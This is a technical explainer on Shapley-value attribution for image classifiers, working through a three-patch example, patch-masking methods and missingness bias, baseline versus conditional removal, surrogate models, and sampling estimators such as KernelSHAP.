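# Shapley-value optimization for explaining vision models

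## What does a Shapley value say about an image?

In image classification, a Shapley value is a number that measures how much one part of an image contributed to the classifier's score for a class. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) traces the work to his doctoral dissertation at Princeton. Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2010, then Lundberg and Lee in 2017 under the name SHAP, applied it to machine learning by treating a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the earnings. Shapley-value optimization is the group of methods that obtain these numbers for vision models (neural networks that take images as input), either by solving a fitting problem or by training a network to output them.

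### The score and the heatmap

An image classifier returns one raw number, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be positive or negative and has no fixed upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the logit for "dog" rises by one and the others stay the same, the odds of "dog" against any other class grow by a factor of about 2.7.

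An attribution method picks one class and scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to the model's output for that class. Colouring the parts by their scores produces a heatmap. The parts can be single pixels, but here they are usually patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The vision transformer (ViT) already divides images into such patches, which it treats as a sequence of tokens and relates by attention. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) describes a typical input of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches.

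A heatmap describes a model, and only indirectly the picture. If a classifier relies on lawns to recognise dogs, a correct heatmap for "dog" colours the grass, and one that colours only the animal is wrong, even though it looks more sensible.

*Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2025) sorts explanation methods into two families. Post-hoc methods, such as SHAP and the gradient-based Grad-CAM, explain models that were trained without regard to the explanation. Their main advantage is that they work on existing classifiers. Self-explaining models produce attributions as part of making a prediction; ProtoPNet, for instance, classifies an image by comparing it with learned prototypes. Fan and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods often misrepresent the model, and that self-explaining models often need training from scratch, lose accuracy,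 or use extra memory and computation. Both criticisms need checking against measurements because the paper proposes its own alternative, a standard classifier fine-tuned to output Shapley values along with its prediction.

### Patches as players

The players are the n patches of one image. A coalition S is a subset of patches that stay visible while the rest are hidden, and the value function v(S) is the model's score for the chosen class when only S is visible. How to hide patches from a network that takes whole images as input is a separate problem, so we assume for now that v(S) is available for every S.

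What patch i adds to a coalition, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is its marginal contribution. This depends on the company. A patch with the dog's left eye may add a good deal to an empty image and next to nothing to one that already shows the rest of the face. Shapley's rule takes an average over all the company that a patch could have:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with the sum running over every coalition S that leaves out i.

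The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is the probability that, if the patches appear one at a time in random order, exactly the patches in S are visible just before i appears. There are n! possible orders. The patches in S can come first in |S|! ways, followed by i, and the remaining patches can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. So φᵢ is the average amount that i adds when it appears. Since the probabilities add up to 1, φᵢ has the same units as v. If v is a logit, the Shapley value is also in logits.

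Covert and colleagues write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size |S| that omit i. It is easier to see from this form than from the factorials that every coalition size, from none of the other patches to all of them, has the same total weight, even though there are far more coalitions of medium size than of the extreme sizes.

Each class has its own value function and so its own game. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that any rule with Shapley's properties must treat each output separately. An image therefore has one Shapley heatmap per class rather than a single joint heatmap, and the same patch can score high for "dog" and below zero for "cat".

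### A game with three patches

Suppose an image has three patches: A shows a dog's head, B its body and C some grass. The logit for "dog" depends on which patches are visible, as follows.

| Visible patches | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 13 |

The grass is worth nothing alone and adds nothing to the body, but it adds 1 to the head and 4 to the head and body together. Three patches can arrive in six orders, few enough to write out.

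| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Average | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 13 |

The last row holds the Shapley values. The formula gives the same numbers without listing the orders. For the head, the weights are 2/6 for joining the empty image, 1/6 for joining the body, 1/6 for joining the grass and 2/6 for joining both, so φ(A) = (2×4 + 1×7 + 1×5 + 2×11)/6 = 42/6 = 7. The values must sum to 13 because the logit goes from 0 to 13 in every order, so each of the six rows totals 13 and so does their average.

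A cruder method, leave-one-out, hides one patch at a time from the full image and records how much the logit drops. Hiding the head lowers the logit from 13 to 2, a drop of 11. Hiding the body lowers it by 8, and hiding the grass lowers it by 4. These drops add up to 23, which is 10 more than the 13 to be divided among the patches.

The surplus comes from interactions, the parts of a score that appear only when several patches are visible together. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to separate them that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Each coalition's credit is its value minus the credits of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In the dog image, the head alone has a credit of 4 and the body alone 2. Head and body together score 9, so the pair has a credit of 3. Head and grass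 have a credit of 1, and body and grass have none. The last 3 appear only when all three patches are visible, bringing the total credit to 13.

Leave-one-out assigns each credit in full to every patch that takes part in it, because hiding any one of them removes the whole credit. The single-patch credits (6 in all) count once, the pair credits (4) twice and the triple credit (3) three times, for a total of 6 + 8 + 9 = 23. Shapley values instead divide each credit equally among its members. The head receives 4, plus half of 3, half of 1 and a third of 3, which is 7 again. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, give an extreme example, a game worth 1 when everyone takes part and 0 otherwise. Removing any player lowers the worth to 0, so leave-one-out assigns 1 to each player, even though there is only 1 to divide among them.

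Removing only the head lowers the logit by 11. The head's Shapley value of 7 does not measure this drop, so a reader who uses it to predict the drop will underestimate it by 4.

### Four axioms and one rule

An average over orders is only one way to split 13. The case for it rests on four properties that one might want of any fair division, and which game theorists treat as axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(all patches) − v(no patches), the score of the full image minus the score of the empty one.
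- Symmetry: two patches that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a patch that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each patch's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two; if all the scores double, so do the attributions.

Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule with all of these properties, though he grouped them differently. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, lists three axioms. Under the first, if only the members of some coalition T ever affect the score, they share exactly v(T). Efficiency and dummy both follow from this axiom.

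The uniqueness proof in Narahari is short enough to work through on the dog image. It starts with an all-or-nothing game, worth 1 if every patch in some set T is visible and 0 otherwise. Patches outside T get 0 by the dummy axiom, and those inside T get equal amounts by symmetry. The amounts total 1 by efficiency, so each patch in T must get 1 divided by the size of T. Every game is a weighted sum of these games in exactly one way, and for the dog image the weights are the credits computed above: 4 for A, 2 for B, 3 for the pair A and B, 1 for A and C, and 3 for all three. By linearity, each patch's value is the sum of its equal shares of these credits, so the head's value can only be 7.

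Without linearity, the other three axioms would allow any three numbers that sum to 13 on the dog image alone, because no two of its patches are interchangeable and none is idle. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) states linearity for classifiers as the requirement that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Linearity also means that subtracting the "cat" heatmap from the "dog" heatmap, both on logits, gives the exact Shapley heatmap for the gap between the two logits, which is often what a person wants to know. Hamilton and colleagues note that replacing linearity with monotonicity leads to the same rule. Lundberg and Lee's version of the axioms takes this route under other names, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists as local accuracy (the explanation's output matches the model's), missingness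 (an absent feature gets nothing) and consistency (if a change to the model raises a feature's contribution or leaves it alone, the attribution does not fall).

Shapley proved his 1953 theorem for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never earn less by joining than they earned apart. Image classifiers can violate this condition. Two patches with the same evidence, such as the two ears of one dog, might each produce a logit of 5 alone but only 6 together. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) gives a proof that covers all games, including these.

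### What the axioms leave open

The theorem takes v as given and does not specify how to choose it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that this choice substantially affects the attributions.

The Shapley values also depend on the scale of the score. Fan and colleagues use the logit, while Covert and colleagues use the probability of the class. If the dog classifier has just one other class, whose logit stays at 0, the probability of "dog" is 50% for the empty image, 98% with the head alone, 88% with the body alone and almost 100% for the full image. With these probabilities, the same Shapley formula gives the head about 0.302, the body 0.196 and the grass 0.002, for a total of 0.5. The grass's share of the total falls from nearly 12% on the logit scale (1.5 out of 13) to less than half a percent on the probability scale,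 because the probability is already close to its maximum by the time the grass adds anything.

Both heatmaps satisfy all four axioms and describe the same classifier on the same image. Which is better depends on whether the user cares about the model's accumulated evidence or its output confidence. A Shapley heatmap published without its value function is therefore hard to interpret.

### Faithfulness

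Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what the model actually depends on. One could check it for three patches against the complete table of scores, but for real images researchers mostly rely on tests that need less computation. The most common are insertion and deletion, which Covert and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko. The insertion test reveals patches from most to least important and measures the area under the curve of the model's score, so a higher result is better. The deletion test hides them in the same order, so a lower result is better. With the ranking head, body, grass, the dog's logit goes 0, 4, 9, 13 under insertion and 13, 2, 0, 0 under deletion. The average heights of the two curves are 6.5 and about 2.8, and the reverse ranking would swap them. Both tests use only the ranking, so the leave-one-out numbers 11, 8 and 4 get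 the same results as the Shapley values 7, 4.5 and 1.5, even though the leave-one-out numbers add up to 23 and the full image's logit is 13.

### Two senses of "optimization"

The word "optimization" in this field refers to two different activities. One is to find the Shapley values of a single image as the solution of a fitting problem. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trace the result behind it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Look for n numbers that sum to v(all patches) − v(no patches) and that, when added up over the visible patches, come as close as possible to the model's real score for every partial coalition:

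minimise Σ p(S) × [ v(S) − v(no patches) − (sum of φᵢ over the patches in S) ]²

When the weights p(S) are the Shapley kernel, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. This is easy to check in the three-patch game because all six partial coalitions have equal weight. The values 7, 4.5 and 1.5 predict 11.5 for head plus body, where the true logit is 9, and 7 for the head alone, where it is 4. The six squared errors add up to 52. The split 5, 5 and 3 also sums to 13, but its squared errors add up to 65, and every other split that sums to 13 also gives a total above 52. The error cannot reach zero because the fitted model is additive, meaning it has no interactions between patches, and the patches in the dog image do interact.

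The other activity is to train a network so that its outputs are Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, an explainer, on this same squared error, averaged over many images and classes. Fan and colleagues build the task into the classifier. Their network outputs one number per patch for each class and adds these up to get the class logit, and its training minimises

total loss = classification loss + λ × Shapley loss

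where λ sets how much the explanations count against accuracy. Adding up the patch outputs guarantees efficiency with an empty-image score of zero, but a network that printed 5, 5 and 3 for the dog would have that property too. It is left to the Shapley loss to pull the outputs towards 7, 4.5 and 1.5, and since the same network also supplies v(S), those targets shift as the training goes on.

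## How can a model be shown only part of an image?

Unlike the three-patch game, a real classifier does not come with a complete table of scores. It computes its output from a full grid of pixel values and, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), is undefined on partial input. So v(S) has no value until we choose what replaces the hidden patches.

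The choice of what replaces hidden patches changes the heatmap even if the classifier and the image stay the same. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many black pixels "dog". Suppose the classifier in the table has this tendency, and each blacked-out patch adds 2 to its "dog" logit. The full image has no black patches and still scores 13, while the fully black image now scores 6 instead of 0. Revealing a patch removes the 2 points that blacking it out had added, so each Shapley value falls by 2. The head gets 5, the body 2.5 and the grass −0.5. The grass now counts as evidence against a dog, although the classifier's scores for ordinary photographs haven't changed.

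### Painting over patches

The simplest way to hide a patch is to overwrite it with one colour, usually black. If the software first subtracts the dataset's average colour from every image, setting the patch to zero in the network's input gives it that average colour instead. Other common fillers are random colours, noise and a blurred copy of the patch. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) see no clear justification for treating any of these as a good substitute for a missing patch.

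Filling hidden patches with a fixed colour doesn't change patches that are already that colour, so they add zero to every coalition and their Shapley values are exactly zero. With black as the filler, this could affect most of the cat in a photograph of a black cat. An average grey causes the same problem for grey patches instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a model of people's measurements. If the average person's measurements are the filler, someone of average height and weight gets zero for both.

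Blur has a different weakness, which is that it hides too little. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what an entirely blurred image showed. A classifier may also be able to, and then revealing a sharp patch adds less than it should.

One can also fill the gaps with patches from other images. These have natural colours and textures, but a patch may contain an object of its own. Averaging the model's output over many different patches reduces the effect of any one object, but it requires many more model runs, and each image is still an unnatural collage.

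### Missingness bias

Painting over patches is the usual method because convolutional networks, the standard image models before transformers, need a value for every pixel. Such a network slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixel values under the filter at each position. It can't compute this sum where pixels are missing, and pushing the remaining patches together to close the gap would create a different picture.

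Jain and colleagues measured how the filler affects predictions. They took 10,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and removed 16-by-16-pixel patches step by step. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and left out the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters.

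With half of each image black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main cause. With only a quarter of the image black, the ResNet's new predictions were already mostly unrelated to the original class. The ViT kept its original prediction for much longer, and when it changed, the new class tended to be related. For a picture of a flatworm, the ResNet's predictions included jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling, while the ViT's included sea slug.

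Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias: the model responds to the pattern of the mask instead of the visible part of the image. They found similar results when they filled the masked area with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the masked area reduced the bias but did not remove it. Three other convolutional architectures behaved like ResNet-50, so the problem is not specific to that network.

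They also tested how the bias affects explanations from LIME, which switches parts of an image on and off at random, records the logit each time and fits a linear model to the results. For each image, they computed LIME explanations with eight filler colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the rankings from two colours agreed barely more than random rankings would. LIME weights the coalitions differently from Shapley values, but both methods fit numbers to a model's outputs on masked images, so Shapley values computed by blacking out parts of a ResNet's input probably also depend heavily on the filler colour.

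Jain and colleagues reduced this bias by retraining the ResNet with half of the patches in every training image blacked out at random. Its predictions became much more stable under masking, and LIME's explanations became distinguishable from random ones.

### Leaving tokens out

A vision transformer can process part of an image without fillers. It adds a position code to each patch's token and can then work with any number of tokens, so deleting a token after this step hides its patch. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the dog's head is still marked as being at the top left.

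Graphics processors work best when every image in a batch has the same number of tokens, so Covert and colleagues keep the hidden tokens and mask the attention to them. In each attention layer, every token computes a match score with every other token. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the token takes a weighted average of the others' contents. Setting a hidden token's match score to minus infinity before the softmax gives it a weight of zero. Doing this in every layer stops information in the hidden patch from reaching the visible ones, so the output is the same as if the token had been removed.

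Masking a token before the softmax affects the remaining tokens' weights differently from masking it after. Suppose four tokens have equal match scores and one is hidden. If the masking comes before the softmax, the other three get a weight of one third each. If it comes after, they stay at one quarter each, which adds up to only 0.75, so the next layer receives a weaker signal than it did in training.

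A transformer can also work with blacked-out pixels. Jain and colleagues found that this caused far less bias in ViT-S than in the ResNet, though more than dropping tokens did. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the comparison on several partly masked images. The transformers still predict the right class when the masked tokens are dropped, while ResNet-50 predicts plausible but wrong ones. These are selected examples, so the evidence for the size of the effect still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments.

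### Ten and zero, or five and five

Dropping tokens lets us run the model on part of an image, but researchers disagree about what the score of that part should be.

Suppose a photo agency prints a small logo in two corners of some of its horse pictures, always in both or in neither. A classifier uses only the first corner and gives "horse" a score of 10 if the logo is there and 0 if not. The logo is rare, so the average score over all images is close to zero. In a picture with the logos, what Shapley value should each corner get?

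Baseline removal replaces the hidden parts of an image with a fixed filler, such as grey. The score is 10 when only the first corner is visible. It is 0 when only the second is visible, because the corner the model uses to detect the logo is then grey. The Shapley values are 10 for the first corner and 0 for the second.

Under conditional removal, v(S) is the average of the model's score over all images that match the visible patches. A logo in the second corner guarantees one in the first, so v(S) is 10 when either corner is visible. Whichever corner is revealed first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each corner has a Shapley value of 5.

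| Visible corners | neither | first | second | both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline removal | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 and 0 |
| Conditional removal | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 |

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue for 10 and 0. They say that a feature the model never uses should get nothing, and that conditional removal breaks this rule. The dummy axiom from game theory does not prevent this because it applies to v, not to the model, and the second corner does change v in the conditional game. In a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, they found that conditional removal still gave those seven non-zero values. They also prove that baseline removal is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model itself, including dummy, linearity and symmetry. Their theorem assumes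 that the user has already chosen a baseline, so it does not help the user choose between black and grey.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach the same conclusion from causal theory. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. To find a cause's effect, one sets its value by hand and leaves the other causes alone, instead of observing it with whatever usually accompanies it. So they fill the gaps with values drawn from other examples, regardless of what is visible, and average the model's outputs. This is called marginal or interventional removal. In the logo example it also gives 10 and 0, since a random image almost never has a logo in the first corner. The SHAP software had used this average only as a convenient approximation to the conditional one, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the correct choice and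 that attempts to "improve" it are mistaken.

Frye and colleagues argue for the 5 and 5 split. They object mainly that the other methods run the model on inputs that never occur, such as a picture with one logo. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output could be anything. They also object that the formula inside a model can mislead. For example, one classifier might read the first corner, another the second, and a third might average the two. All three give the same output on every real image. Baseline removal gives the corners 10 and 0 for the first classifier, 0 and 10 for the second, and 5 and 5 for the third, while conditional removal gives 5 and 5 for all three.

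The choice of removal method matters if somebody wants to hide what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. With marginal removal, the importance of sex dropped to zero, so an auditor using that method would have cleared a model that had hardly changed. Conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks.

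Another test used synthetic data for which the correct explanation was known. Each point had 20 features. In normal points, all features were close to one common value, while in outliers the first five were at the opposite value. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore rank those five highest. Marginal removal failed to do this in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional removal failed far less often. However, the outliers were defined by a broken correlation between features, so the test favors methods that take correlations into account.

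Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think both sides are right about different tasks. They trained a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with those ranked most important. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional one gave credit to features the model did not use. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, since the model had used only some genes from each correlated group. They conclude that marginal removal suits most explanations of a model, and conditional removal suits research into the real-world process that produced the data.

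For someone debugging a vision model, 10 and 0 is the more useful answer, because covering the second logo would change nothing, while a heatmap that gives it 5 suggests that it would. But the models of Chen and colleagues were linear, and linear models behave predictably even on inputs that never occur. An image network may not, as the crossword puzzles show. Baseline removal can identify which corner the network uses only if the grey squares do not themselves disturb the network.

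*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise. It fills the gaps independently of what is visible but counts only the results that look like plausible data. In the logo example, the result is again 5 and 5, because a visible logo is plausible only with the other logo. More recent work tends to follow the approach of Frye and colleagues. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional removal throughout, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it the standard, though for tabular data rather than images.

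### Training a surrogate

Conditional removal needs an average over all images that agree with the visible patches, but a dataset hardly ever contains more than one. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if the average uses only exact matches, and no other example shares any value with the input, then fixing a single feature leaves only the input itself. The first feature to appear gets the whole score in every order, so all features end up with equal values, and the heatmap for a photograph would be a single colour.

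So another model has to estimate the average. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generative model to fill in the hidden part, then averaging the classifier's outputs over many plausible completions, or training a network to output the average directly. The second method is less flexible, but they found it more accurate and stable. Vision researchers have mostly built on it, and they call the network a surrogate.

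A surrogate g is usually a copy of the classifier f that receives an image with patches missing and learns to match what f outputs for the complete image. Covert and colleagues and Jethani and colleagues both train it with the same loss:

minimise the average, over images x and coalitions S, of KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) )

x_S denotes the visible patches of x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of class probabilities, p, is from another, q. It equals Σ p_y × log(p_y / q_y), summed over the classes y. It is zero if p and q agree and positive otherwise. Training uses only images, random masks and the classifier's own outputs, so it needs no labels.

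The surrogate cannot match f exactly, since many different images can share the same visible patches. Suppose a furry patch occurs in two equally common images, and f gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. From the patch alone, g has to give one answer for both. The part of the expected loss that depends on g is −0.6 × log g − 0.4 × log(1 − g), which is smallest at g = 0.6, the average of the two. The same holds for any number of images and classes, so the best possible surrogate is

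g*(x_S) = E[ f(x) | x_S ]

or in words, the expected prediction given the visible patches. This is the conditional value function. If f outputs the true probability of each class, then g* outputs the true probability given only what is visible.

The result holds for probabilities but not for logits. If there is only one class besides "dog", the two predictions correspond to log-odds of about 2.20 and −0.85, which average 0.67, while the surrogate's 0.6 corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. A method that takes its scores from a surrogate's logits therefore doesn't use the original classifier's expected logit.

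Covert and colleagues hide patches by masking the attention, while Jethani and colleagues replace the hidden features with a special value that never occurs in real data. Using a special value also works for networks without tokens. In training, Covert and colleagues draw the number of visible patches uniformly from 0 to 196, and Jethani and colleagues sample coalitions with the Shapley kernel. In theory, both sampling schemes have the same optimum. A trained surrogate needs only one run per coalition, which takes much less computation than averaging over many fillers, and both groups use it to train their explainers.

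### The patch-removal experiment

Covert and colleagues tested whether a surrogate is worth using for vision transformers. They used ViT-Base classifiers for three datasets: ten ImageNet classes (ImageNette), bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal (MURA), and 37 breeds of cats and dogs. They removed random patches from each image using seven methods.

Five of the seven methods used the original classifier: masking the attention before the softmax, masking it after, setting the pixels to zero, setting the tokens to zero, and inserting random patches from the dataset. The other two used classifiers fine-tuned with the KL loss, one with masked attention and one with zeroed pixels. Each method was evaluated by the KL divergence between the prediction for the complete image and the prediction for the partial image.

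Most methods changed the predictions little when less than 25% of the patches were removed, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. As more patches were removed, the methods without fine-tuning gave predictions increasingly far from the originals. The two fine-tuned versions stayed closest at every level of removal and performed similarly. Training the network on incomplete images seems to matter more than exactly how the patches are removed.

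Some of this advantage comes from training the fine-tuned models on the same quantity that the experiment measures. Even a perfect surrogate would have a divergence above zero, because removing patches removes information. But this unavoidable part is the same for all methods at a given level of removal, so the differences between methods show how far each one is from the conditional average.

Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight, so about three quarters of the weight falls on coalitions with more than a quarter of the image missing. If a masking method works well only for small gaps, most of the heatmap would come from unreliable scores.

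These findings seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who also retrained their ViT-S with half of the tokens missing. They saw hardly any difference from the original and concluded that vision transformers need no retraining. However, they counted how often the top class changed, and a classifier's probabilities can shift considerably without changing its top class. This may not be the full explanation, because Covert and colleagues report similar results for accuracy, and the models and datasets also differed. The stricter measure is the better guide here because Shapley values depend on the score, not just the top class.

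### Does a surrogate explain the original model?

A surrogate has its own weights, so its Shapley values may explain the surrogate rather than the classifier that people actually use. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 about their own proposal to retrain models on masked images. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, what one learns from the retrained model might not hold for the original.

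In the logo example, the original classifier doesn't use the second corner, so it scores 0 when given only that corner. The surrogate learns during fine-tuning that a logo there means a score of 10. Supporters of conditional removal consider this correct, because 10 is the original model's expected score. But for someone who wants to know which pixels the original uses, the surrogate has added a dependence on the second corner that the original doesn't have.

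The formula for g* describes a perfect surrogate, but in practice a trained one falls short by an unknown amount. It may disagree with the original classifier even on complete images, because these made up only about one in 197 of the training cases used by Covert and colleagues. When the two disagree, the Shapley values add up to the surrogate's score for the image, not the classifier's.

One option is to train the classifier itself on randomly masked images from the start. Covert and colleagues show that the model that minimizes the usual classification loss on these images outputs the true probability of each class given the visible patches. This classifier needs no surrogate, because v(S) is its own output. They obtained similar results when they explained a classifier of this kind. Fan and colleagues train a classifier on masked images and Shapley values together.

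This answer does not help with the many existing classifiers that were trained without missing patches. Their owners can retrain them, which produces a different model, or use a surrogate and accept the objection. The dispute over the logos also matters much less for a model trained with masks. Such a model has learned to use the second logo when the first is missing, so values of 5 and 5 describe its actual behavior.

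## How many model runs does one explanation take?

An image with 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ coalitions, or about 10⁵⁹. The Shapley formula uses the model's score for every coalition, and each score takes one run. At a billion runs a second, this would take about 10⁵⁰ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Exact shortcuts exist for models with a simple known structure, such as linear models and decision trees, but not for neural networks in general. For these networks, people estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and the number of runs depends on how large the sample has to be. The same sample works for all classes, because each run returns a score for every class.

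### Revealing patches in random order

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. It draws a random order, reveals the patches one by one, records what each adds, and averages the results over many orders. With 196 patches, each order takes 195 runs. The empty and full images take one additional run each, and all orders share these two runs.

In the three-patch game, the true values for the head, body and grass are 7, 4.5 and 1.5. The order head, body, grass gives them 4, 5 and 4, so the head gets 3 too little. The reverse order gives the head 11, the body 2 and the grass 0, so the head gets 4 too much. Averaging the two orders gives 7.5, 3.5 and 2, each within 1 of its true value.

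The errors cancel because, in any order, a pair's credit from the Harsanyi calculation goes entirely to whichever patch arrives second. The reverse order gives it to the other patch, so the average splits it equally, as Shapley values do. The only remaining error comes from the credit of 3 that needs all three patches. It goes to the last patch to arrive, which is the grass in one order and the head in the other. On average, the grass and the head get 1.5 each from this credit and the body gets nothing, although each patch should get 1.

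The three possible pairs of opposite orders give the head values of 7.5, 7.5 and 6, which have a variance of 0.5. Averaging two independently drawn orders takes the same number of runs but has a variance of 4.5, nine times as much.

Even with pairing, permutation sampling uses its runs inefficiently. Each run scores one coalition, which helps estimate at most two of the 196 values, those of the patch just added and the patch added next. The error also shrinks slowly, because the standard deviation of such an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Ten times the precision therefore takes a hundred times as many runs (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*).

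### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, which they introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses every run for all patches at once. It starts from the fitting problem in the first section, in which the Shapley kernel weights each coalition's squared error:

w(S) = 1 / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The fit leaves out the empty and the full image because the kernel would divide by zero for them. The efficiency constraint forces an exact fit for these two images, as an infinite weight would.

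To see why the solution is the Shapley values, consider moving a little credit from patch j to patch i. This keeps the total unchanged and affects the fit only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. These come in twins, T with i and T with j, where T is a coalition that contains neither. Both twins have the same size and therefore the same weight. At the minimum, moving credit in either direction can't reduce the error, and this condition works out to:

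φᵢ − φⱼ = the weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all T

The difference between the values of patches i and j is therefore how much more i adds than j, on average, when each joins the same set T of other patches. The original Shapley formula leads to the same equation. Subtracting its expression for φⱼ from the one for φᵢ gives each T the weight |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, which is n times the kernel weight of either T ∪ {i} or T ∪ {j}. The fit and the formula agree on every difference and on the total, so they agree on every value.

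For the head and the body, T can be the empty image or the grass. With the empty image, the head scores 4 and the body scores 2, a difference of 2. With the grass, they score 5 and 2, a difference of 3. The average difference is 2.5, which matches the difference between their Shapley values, 7 − 4.5.

One can also check the whole solution at once. For three patches, the kernel weight is 1/(3 × 1 × 2) for a single patch and 1/(3 × 2 × 1) for a pair, so all six partial coalitions have a weight of 1/6. The residuals, the differences between the real scores and the fitted ones, are:

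| Visible patches | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real score | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Fitted score | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Residual | −3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −4 |

With equal weights, the error is smallest when the residuals of the coalitions containing a patch have the same sum for every patch. The residuals are −3, −2.5 and −3.5 for the head, −2.5, −2.5 and −4 for the body, and −1.5, −3.5 and −4 for the grass, so each set sums to −9. With the split 5, 5 and 3, the sums are −5, −10 and −12, so moving credit from the grass to the head would reduce the error.

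The mean squared residual at the solution is 52/6, or about 8.7. The interactions that keep it above zero are also why sampling needs many model runs. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel, runs the model on each, and solves the least-squares problem for that sample alone. For an additive model, any sample large enough to determine all the values would give them exactly. For other models, the result depends on which coalitions are sampled. If the sample contains only the head and the head with the body, the fit for the dog image is 4, 5 and 4, the same poor estimate as from a single order.

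### Pairing a coalition with its complement

KernelSHAP's equivalent of reversing the order is to run the model on both the coalition it draws and the complement, which shows exactly the patches that the coalition hides. In the example above, this adds two runs, one showing the body and the grass and the other showing only the grass. The fit then gives 7.5, 3.5 and 2, the same values as the two opposite orders.

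Pairing was popular for years before anyone could fully explain why it works so well. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) split every score into an odd part, which is half the difference between a coalition's score and its complement's, and an even part, which is half their sum. The head scores 4 and its complement 2, so the head's odd part is 1 and its even part is 3. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Adding 10 to the scores of both the head and its complement would therefore not change any patch's value. The even part acts as noise in the fit when coalitions are drawn singly, but it cancels when they are drawn in pairs.

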